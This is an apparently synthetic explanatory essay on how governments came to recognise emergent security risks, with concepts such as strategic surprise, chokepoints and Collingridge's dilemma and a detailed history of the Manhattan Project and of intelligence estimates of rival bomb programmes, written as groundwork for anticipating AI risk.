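# How governments recognised nuclear, cyber and biological risks, and what the record teaches about anticipating AI risk

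## What is an emergent national security risk, and which cases make up the record?

An emergent national security risk is a danger that appears as a technology develops or spreads, and that was not part of the technology's original purpose or covered by existing security plans. The scientists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 wanted to know what happens to uranium when it is bombarded with neutrons. The engineers who linked computers in the 1960s wanted to share expensive machines, and the biologists who first spliced DNA from different organisms, in the early 1970s, wanted a tool for studying genes. In each field, a competent person warned early on that the work could do serious harm, and governments then had to decide how much of the warning to believe.

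"Emergent risk" has no settled definition, so the one above is provisional. The concept overlaps with strategic surprise, an older idea with a long literature, mostly about military attacks. A strategic surprise is a development that overturns a government's planning assumptions and forces a major response. An emergent risk need not be a surprise, since officials may foresee it and prepare for it. Pearl Harbor was a strategic surprise but not an emergent risk, because Japan used familiar kinds of ships and aircraft.

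### How a technology can surprise a government

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) extend the idea of surprise from war to technology in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, published that May by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. They call their framework provisional. They begin with the reasons military surprises succeed. Attackers deceive, as Russia did when it disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Analysts see the evidence and dismiss it. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Leaders have more urgent things to deal with. Agencies fail to share the information they each hold, as happened before 11 September 2001. All of these causes except deception can occur without an enemy, so they also apply to technologies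 that nobody intended as weapons.

On this account, whether a surprise is strategic depends partly on who causes it. A power-altering capability in a rival's hands can be strategic even if the United States had it first. The surprised party must also be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. The paper's main example is R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Anyone could download R1's trained parameters and run it, and it performed close to the frontier models, the most capable at the time. It shocked the American policy community, which had assumed that China could not build competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications and patents had documented the progress as it happened. The lab behind the framework used the same case at its first meeting, in June 2026, according to Stanford University (2026).

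Two further criteria concern effects. First, the disruption must be deep in at least one domain. Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, since their mere existence makes adversaries rethink alliances and war plans. Second, the development must warrant a major response. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that this criterion makes strategic status "somewhat discretionary", because it depends on how policymakers react. A government that ignores a grave development may then not have suffered a strategic surprise. A study of how slowly governments respond would exclude the worst cases if it used this criterion, which is a good reason to distinguish the risk from the surprise.

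The paper identifies six points in a technology's life at which it can surprise a government. Sometimes the surprise is the discovery itself. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and its wide use from the 1940s changed death rates and, over time, the age structure of populations. Such discoveries are rare and at first hard to tell from errors. Cold fusion would have been one if it had worked. More often, governments know that something is coming but misjudge the timing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, well before American intelligence expected it, and the shock helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. People can also find a new use for a familiar product. Manufacturers sold small quadcopter drones for aerial photography, and soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades.

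The way a technology spreads can also be surprising. Facebook began as a network for college students and a decade later was a source of news across the world, whereas most American households did not have electric light until almost seventy years after Edison's light bulb. Some effects appear long after the invention, as when the printing press helped overturn political and religious authority. Other effects depend on a combination of technologies. Engineers designed the internet to connect mainframe computers, and it reshaped ordinary life only after personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks had spread.

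These categories overlap, as Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge. They forecast that governments will more often fail to foresee an unplanned use than an invention. If they are right, anyone who tracks only laboratory breakthroughs will miss the more common source of surprise. One remedy they propose is red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker to find weaknesses. They warn that red teams fail when the players know too little about the adversary and act as they themselves would.

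### Dual use, general-purpose technology and chokepoints

How much a government can do about a dangerous technology depends heavily on the technology's other uses. European Union export rules define dual-use items as goods, technology and software with both civil and military uses. *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page on Guichet.lu, gives examples including computers above a certain capacity and naturally occurring strains of virus such as Ebola. This definition suits export officials, but it leaves out use by criminals and cults, who are not military users. A more practical definition covers any technology that has civilian uses and also military or harmful ones. In *Strategic Latency*, a volume they edited at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Davis and Nacht (2018) hold that most technologies are dual-use in this sense. Nuclear technology, for example, provides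 medical treatment and electricity as well as bombs. But if most technologies qualify, the label gives a government little help in deciding which ones to worry about.

A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. The term comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), which lists three features of such technologies: many industries use them as inputs, they have much room for improvement, and each improvement makes research in the industries that use them more productive. Computing clearly belongs in this class, unlike nuclear weapons. The third feature matters most for security, because restricting a general-purpose technology slows invention in every industry that builds on it and so gives many people a reason to object.

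A chokepoint is a scarce input through which someone can control a technology. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* uses the word more widely, for any concentrated point of passage or dependency, from the Strait of Hormuz to the banking network SWIFT. For weapons, the standard example is enriched uranium, because natural uranium will not make a bomb and enriching it takes a large industrial plant that is hard to build and hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that would make this possible: large clusters of chips draw enough power to be detectable, sellers can refuse a buyer, officials can count the chips, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them.

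Controls on a chokepoint can be useful even if they are imperfect, but the gaps matter. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, its engineers responded by fitting their software closely to the hardware they had. Malicious computer code and living microbes are much harder to control because both are easy to copy. In those fields, the need for tacit knowledge often slows would-be attackers. This is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not convey. C. Wes Spain, in a chapter of Davis and Nacht's volume, counts it among the factors that decide whether a weapons team succeeds, along with management and the local work culture. Analysts who look only at the technical side tend to miss all of these factors.

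### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Many effects appear only when people deploy a technology at scale, and by then firms, jobs and habits have formed around it, which gives people reasons to defend it.

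Spain applies the dilemma to intelligence agencies, whose job is to warn in time. Scientific discoveries usually come long before the technologies they make possible. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1887 that metal objects reflect radio waves, and radar entered military service about fifty years later. Yet officials who hear of a danger decades away will attend to something more pressing, and once the danger is proven they may have little time to act. Spain thinks this may undermine the premise of early warning about technology.

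That is probably too gloomy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that forty years of experience refute the dilemma in its starkest form. It treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, so one can be good when the other is bad. When biologists first worried about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), knowledge was so poor that experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. But the researchers formed a small, close community that relied on public funds, so a pause was feasible, and work resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though the article allows that this may have been luck. Regulators did well with pollution because they already understood the chemistry of the emissions, even when the factories and cars were new. The hard cases combine poor knowledge with poor control.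 According to the article, they include loosely defined fields such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, in which one name covers many different activities.

To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, making decisions that people can later correct, and stopping any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his work.

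### Warning, recognition and response

Comparing governments across the better part of a century requires the same clock for every case. Three dates provide one:

- **Warning** is the first documented statement of a specific danger by someone competent to judge it.
- **Recognition** is the point at which a government body with authority accepts the danger in a formal document or decision.
- **Response** is the first substantial money, binding rule or standing organisation devoted to the danger.

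The approach has a precedent in environmental policy. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in various hazards dated the early warnings and traced what people did with them.

Words such as "specific", "competent" and "substantial" require judgement, which can greatly change how long a government seems to have taken to respond. In an invented case, an engineer publishes a note in 1990 showing that a cheap new radio chip can jam aircraft landing systems. In 1996 the transport ministry accepts the finding in a formal report and pays one official to study it. In 2001 somebody jams an airport, and in 2003 parliament bans unlicensed sales of the chip. By the definitions above, warning came in 1990, recognition in 1996 and response in 2003, so the government took thirteen years. The figure would be two years if counted from the attack, six if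 paying the official counted as the response, and twenty-one if a 1982 thriller with a similar plot counted as the warning. A critic and a defender of the ministry could therefore give different figures and both be accurate.

Real histories have the same problem. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the Soviet atomic test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. They cite a July 1948 memorandum to the president, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). The test took place on 29 August 1949 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*), nearly four years before the most probable date and less than one year before the earliest. Neither gap is as long as five years, and how badly the analysts seem to have erred depends heavily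 on which date is used.

### The three technologies, and what the choice leaves out

| Nuclear weapons | Networked computing | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| 1933: Leo Szilard conceives of a nuclear chain reaction | 1967: Willis Ware describes the security weaknesses of shared computers | 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Roosevelt | 1970: A Pentagon task force under Ware reports on computer security | 1974: Leading biologists call for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments |
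| 1941: Britain's MAUD Committee finds a uranium bomb feasible | 1984: President Reagan signs a directive on computer security | 1975: The Asilomar conference agrees on safety principles for the research |
| 1945: The United States tests the bomb and uses it on Japan | 1988: The Morris worm disrupts thousands of machines | 1984: A cult in Oregon contaminates restaurant food with salmonella |
| 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 1997: A Pentagon exercise tests defences against hackers | 2001: Letters containing anthrax kill five people in the United States |
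| 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 2010: US Cyber Command begins work | 2016: The US intelligence chief includes genome editing among weapons threats |

These three technologies are worth comparing because each grew out of work with other aims, has valuable civilian uses, and posed a danger that dated documents trace from the first warning to a serious response. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan chose the same three, plus aerospace, when they compared AI with earlier technologies in 2017. Long-range missiles fit less well because their builders wanted weapons from the start. Asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals also have well-documented histories of early warning, but they harmed health and the environment, and defence ministries and intelligence services had little involvement.

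The selection has a fairly serious bias towards dangers that turned out to matter. A warning that comes to nothing rarely produces an agency, a treaty or a shelf of histories, so it is much harder to find afterwards. The European Environment Agency's collection had the same problem. Every case in its first volume was a false negative, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones, and a later volume had to take up the question separately. In the security field, false alarms are not hard to find. Despite decades of alarm about bioterrorism, Spain counts only two successful attacks on civilians with pathogens by non-state groups or individuals between 1945 and the late 2010s, those of 1984 and 2001. Nuclear weapons, computing and biotechnology can therefore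 indicate how long governments take when a danger is real, but they are a poor guide to how often a new warning should be believed.

The record is also mostly American, because American archives are the most open. Steury could trace the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb from one estimate to the next, and the agency published his account of its failure in its own journal. Few other states have released comparable files on their misjudgements. The American delays are therefore the best documented, but not necessarily the longest. Much of what historians know about other governments' programmes comes from what American officials believed about them at the time.

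## How did governments come to take the atomic bomb seriously?

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two (fission), releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. Such a chain reaction can power an electricity plant or, if it runs fast enough, a bomb. Physicists in several countries knew this by the end of April 1939, but the British and American governments did not commit to building a bomb until late 1941. The German government had started earlier but never committed to one on a large scale.

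### Szilard's idea and his campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission. He had read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of atomic power on an industrial scale as "moonshine". Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this irritated Szilard into looking for a way to produce such power. He realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a reaction. He also saw the military use at once, partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which features atomic weapons. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

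Szilard told the British government that there was a small but real possibility of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He expected little success because "it will appear to many people premature to take some action" until action is useless. Collingridge described the same difficulty in 1980.

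The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from his patent, and regarded secrecy as alien to science. They were right that the mechanisms he then had in mind would not work. The historian Alex Wellerstein is blunter in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, where he tells Grace that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary". The patent depended on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. An official who turned him down in 1935 made a reasonable judgement on the evidence.

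In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered the missing process, in which neutrons break uranium into lighter elements. After the news spread in January, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

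In mid-March 1939, experiments by Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University showed that each fission releases about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. Fermi agreed to hold back the results after Szilard and Edward Teller, both Hungarian refugees, outvoted him. Szilard's circle then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along despite his doubts.

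Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They believed in open science, needed prompt publication to attract money for nuclear power, and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they could tell, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia had devised. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. An American press release then wrongly credited the French discovery to a group in Washington, which made it look as if the Americans were already publishing. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

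The paper set off several government programmes. In Britain the physicist G. P. Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. A secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April.

Szilard had more success the next year. Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, which would itself serve as an explosive. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission, with no government involvement.

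Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. She found that he kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation, although that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord agrees that the silence on graphite probably pushed the Germans, who had mismeasured it, towards scarce heavy water. But he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Soviet physicists also inferred that there was an American bomb project when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists' schemes had notable successes but did not obviously do good overall.

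The Soviet paper somewhat weakens the case for Szilard's secrecy, but German physicists might have paid more attention to a measurement by Fermi than to the Soviet paper. Secrecy was more likely to work for details such as graphite than for the chain reaction itself, which any good physicist could think of once fission was public.

### A letter to the president and a committee with $6,000

Szilard's other plan was to alert a government that could act. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia had already arranged for Fermi to meet representatives of the US Navy, who expressed interest and asked him to keep them informed. Szilard wanted more than that, and turned to Albert Einstein.

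In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that uranium might soon become an important source of energy. He treated bombs as a secondary possibility, "conceivable -- though much less certain". He imagined a bomb that might destroy a whole port but would be so heavy that it would have to travel by boat. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He did not estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, how much it would cost or when anyone might finish one.

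The letter took two months to reach Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist and informal adviser to the president, presented it on 11 October 1939. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about finding the money, but Sachs convinced him over breakfast the next morning. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action!" A week later, he wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

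Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the Advisory Committee on Uranium, with one officer each from the Army and Navy. It reported on 1 November that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. In February 1940 the Army and Navy supplied $6,000 for materials. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, records that the next contract, for $40,000, did not come until November. A year later, the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

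Some of this caution was justified. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum for Briggs, Szilard (1939) proposed a reactor made of about 100 tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in it. He admitted that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether it would work. Buying some graphite to measure its properties was a sensible first step towards testing the design. The serious failure was that for about two years, according to Ord, nobody in the American programme considered the type of uranium bomb that would work.

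### What Frisch and Peierls calculated

The idea for a bomb made of pure uranium-235 came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham who had time to think about it. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, and only 0.7 per cent is the lighter form (isotope) uranium-235, which Bohr had identified as the part that slow neutrons split. In 1939 Peierls had published a formula for critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, without putting numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's article *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen with a large lump of pure uranium-235.

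Most physicists who had considered a bomb assumed it would need tons of ordinary uranium. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls first explained why a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fail. A neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and hit a nucleus. In that time the heated uranium would expand, the neutrons would escape, and the reaction would stop after releasing roughly as much energy as ordinary high explosive.

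In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the chain reaction, so nothing had to slow them down. The two men reasoned that nearly every collision would cause fission. They assumed a value for the cross-section, which measures how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron, and calculated that a neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

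They also had to show that the ball would explode before it blew itself apart. Their rough estimate of the energy released was

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of the ball, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius, and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold. For slow neutrons τ was at least a ten-thousandth of a second. For fast ones it was four billionths, at least 25,000 times shorter, and because τ enters the formula squared, the difference is enormous. Frisch and Peierls worked through a ball of twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms. It would release about a tenth of all its fission energy, as much as several thousand tons of dynamite. The formula also gives zero when r equals r₀, so a useful bomb must be well above the critical mass.

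The Frisch–Peierls memorandum's estimate of the critical mass was far too low, mainly because the assumed cross-section was much too large. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, about a hundred times the memorandum's figure, although it would have worked with less. Critical mass varies with the cube of the distance a neutron travels, which is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so a fivefold error in the cross-section becomes a 125-fold error in the mass. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an analysis of the physics, nonetheless finds the reasoning fundamentally sound.

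Frisch and Peierls wrote a second, non-technical paper for officials. They said that a bomb would probably destroy the centre of a large city, that no practical shelter would protect the population, and that the most effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb. They doubted that Britain should use such a bomb, because of the civilians it would kill. They also listed things intelligence officers could check, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented a method of separating isotopes. They said their most important assumption was that the critical size was not much larger than a pound. If it was, the bomb would be harder to build, and separating a small sample of uranium-235 would settle the question.

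### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

The British government set up a committee in spring 1940, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. The name came from a telegram in which Bohr sent greetings to "Maud Ray Kent", a former governess of his children. Recipients mistook the words for a coded reference to atomic research.

The MAUD Committee (1941) delivered its report on a uranium bomb to the Ministry of Aircraft Production that July. Its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they now recommended giving the work the highest priority. The committee estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of active material, almost twenty times the earlier estimate of the critical mass, and would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A kind of double gun, weighing no more than a ton, would fire two pieces of uranium together, and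 a modern bomber could carry it. A plant making enough material for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. Industrial firms advised that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

The report also acknowledged its main weakness. Because nothing below the critical mass explodes, nobody could test the principle on a small scale, so the government would have to spend a great deal before it knew for certain whether a bomb would work. The report's cost estimate was far too low. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times the British figure.

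The British findings reached senior American officials by more than one route. Briggs kept them from his own committee's scientists, and in the summer of 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He went round Briggs to Ernest Lawrence, the influential head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, who pressed the case in Washington. OSTI's *The MAUD Report (1941)* states that Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had received a draft through a London liaison office in July. Smyth confirms that Bush and his deputy James Conant saw it informally that summer, before the official copy reached Conant on 3 October. A popular version of the story omits this second route and says the Americans remained ignorant until Oliphant arrived.

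Briggs therefore caused a shorter delay than the legend implies. Bush already had the document, but Oliphant and Lawrence still mattered because they helped get scientists he respected to press him on it. In October, Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the work and pay for it from a special source. A review committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on 6 November that fission explosives might within a few years become "the predominant factor in military action". Bush's organisation announced the enlarged programme in December, just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

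Ord dates the US government's major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the bomb project and it received top priority for materials. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. Approved projects came to only about $300,000 by November 1941, so nearly all of the $15 million must have been spent in the ten months before Groves took charge. In December 1942, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) requested at least $315 million more. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4 per cent of American output, yet its total cost equalled only nine days of the country's war spending.

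### Five wartime programmes

Five powers worked on atomic weapons during the war, which allows a rough comparison. The table uses Ord's assessments of political commitment.

| Country | Commitment | What held the programme back |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Moderate in 1939 | Emigration of scientists, a wrong measurement of graphite, inefficient reactor designs, and no decision to expand in 1942 |
| Britain | Moderate in 1940 | Too little spare industry in wartime |
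| Japan | Moderate in 1941, soon with about 100 researchers | Shortage of uranium |
| Soviet Union | Official programme in 1939, moderate commitment only in 1943 | The German invasion of 1941, shortage of uranium, and a mistaken belief that reactors needed enriched fuel |
| United States | Minor in 1939, major in September 1942 | A slow committee, and no early study of fast neutrons in uranium-235 |

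Germany's early start gained it little. Its government could have afforded a large effort, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. But the evidence suggests that its physicists never considered a fast-neutron bomb. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, their reactor experiment produced more neutrons than it absorbed. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the programme, later saw this as the moment when they could have argued for expanding it, but they did not.

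The Soviet programme also began early, but it lost priority when Germany invaded. It revived partly because of intelligence from Britain and America.

### Why the same physics moved some governments and not others

Credible figures seem to have mattered most. Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, but the MAUD report estimated how much uranium it would need, how it could be made, what it would cost and when it could be ready. Within five months of the draft reaching Bush, the American programme had been reorganised and promised far more money. Two years of warnings without such figures had led to about $300,000 of approved research. The German case is consistent with this explanation, since no comparable estimate of a small, fast-neutron bomb appears to have reached the German leadership.

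New measurements of uranium-235 and growing confidence in isotope separation were also changing minds in America at the time, so the British report's influence is hard to isolate. Smyth stresses that the National Academy's reviewers reached their conclusion independently, without seeing the report. The reputation of the MAUD scientists also helped their figures persuade people. According to OSTI, Bush, Conant and Roosevelt thought highly of these scientists. The same figures from a less distinguished group might have been ignored for longer.

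The most persuasive figures underestimated how much uranium and money a bomb would require. A forecast in 1940 of 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have been nearer the truth, but it might well have ended the project. Bohr had said in 1939 that making a bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory. He overstated the scale, but he judged the industrial effort better than the MAUD Committee did.

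Access to leaders mattered less than the fame of the Einstein letter suggests. Szilard reached the president but got only $6,000. Frisch and Peierls had no such connection, yet their paper led to the MAUD Committee within weeks. Wellerstein thinks a similar American committee would have formed without the letter, and that the timetable would hardly have changed. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviewed a study of the bomb scientists by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. The strong form of their thesis is that only decision makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco accepts a weaker form, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. The history supports the weaker form, since Oliphant was not a decision maker but worked out that Briggs was the obstacle and found people who could get past him.

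War made the work more urgent, mainly because physicists in Britain and America mistakenly feared that Germany was ahead. But it also diverted resources from the work, as it did in the Soviet Union, and the United States decided to expand its effort before it entered the war. War probably explains the scale of the effort in 1942 better than it explains why governments took the bomb seriously.

The influence of individuals is the hardest factor to assess. Ord thinks some people may have hastened or delayed a working bomb by a year or more, and he doubts that America would have had one during the war without British help. He concedes that his list of influential people is subjective and favours those whose actions were easy to see. He counts Bush among those who held the programme back, whereas Wellerstein calls Bush probably the most important single person in getting it started. Both can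 be right if they mean different years, since Bush oversaw the slow work of 1940 and pushed for expansion from the summer of 1941.

### Dates for Britain and the United States

| | Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March 1940: the Frisch-Peierls memorandum | July 1941: the MAUD report | Autumn 1941: a dedicated organisation, code-named Tube Alloys |
| United States | August 1939: Einstein's letter | October 1941: Roosevelt agrees to expand the work | December 1941: the enlarged programme begins |

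Based on these dates, Britain took about a year and a half to respond after being warned, and the United States took about two years and four months. The Briggs and MAUD committees are not counted as responses because their job was to investigate. If they were, the American response would have taken under three months and the British response about one month. Szilard's warnings in the 1930s before the discovery of fission are not counted as warnings because nobody could judge them yet.

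The British figure is the less reliable of the two. Thomson approached his government in spring 1939, and counting from his warning would lengthen the British delay to about two and a half years, although the surviving accounts do not make clear how specific he was. The American delay would grow to just over three years if it were measured to the start of the full industrial effort in September 1942. Britain could not make an effort on that scale during the war.

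## How well did intelligence services judge rival bomb programmes?

In the 1940s American officials overestimated Germany's bomb programme and underestimated the Soviet Union's. They feared a German bomb for about two years after Germany had decided not to build one on a large scale. They expected a Soviet bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one nearly four years earlier. Officials had to judge whether a bomb was possible, when a rival would have one, and whether a rival had one already. By 1942 physicists had largely settled that a bomb was possible. The other two judgements need different kinds of evidence, and officials were much better at detecting a rival's first bomb than at predicting its date.

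### The German bomb scare

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the head of the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop fission bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and had started sooner. The conclusion also suited him because he wanted the American effort to go faster.

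There was some evidence for the fear besides Germany's early start. The Germans quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant that Allied commandos and bombers had damaged, according to HistoryNet. Nobody could think of a use for so much heavy water except in a chain reaction. But all this pointed only to a reactor, not to the huge factories a bomb would need. During 1942 the German authorities had concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

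By the end of 1943, British intelligence had worked out that Germany was not running a crash programme to build a bomb. It had an agent there, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and it could follow Heisenberg's movements so easily that secret work on such a programme seemed unlikely. Groves was not persuaded. In January 1944 he wrote that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely, but could not rule it out until someone explained the reports of German uranium stocks and early interest. His caution was defensible, since a mistake could have led to the destruction of a city. But evidence gathered from outside Germany could hardly have met his standard, and Wellerstein notes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves.

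Groves responded with the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists. In November 1944 the team reached the university at Strasbourg, where the captured scientists would not talk but had left many papers. The team read these, inspected laboratories and tested river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have had doubts until spring 1945, when Allied troops seized the German scientists, their uranium and the small experimental reactor they had been trying to finish at Haigerloch.

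The American project did not slow down when its original reason, a race with Germany, disappeared. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race. By June he described the race in the past tense, as a reason for what the project had already done. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear there was no race. The bomb had begun as a deterrent to Germany and was now a weapon for use against Japan, whose atomic research American intelligence had barely investigated. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that officials assumed Japan had too little uranium, industry and trained staff to build a bomb.

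### What the CIA expected from the Soviet Union

Accounts differ widely on how much earlier than expected the Soviet test came. The American press settled on about two years, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Houghton says almost four years. CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress in October 1949 that his agency had been wrong by only a few months.

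Hillenkoetter's memorandum of 6 July 1948 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Much of the disagreement comes from which date is used. His defence makes sense only if the error is counted from the earlier one. The later date is a fairer test, because the president had been told to expect it.

The forecasts changed over time, as Steury and Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, show:

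| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that US estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. CIA analysts repeated their forecast of 1953 in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

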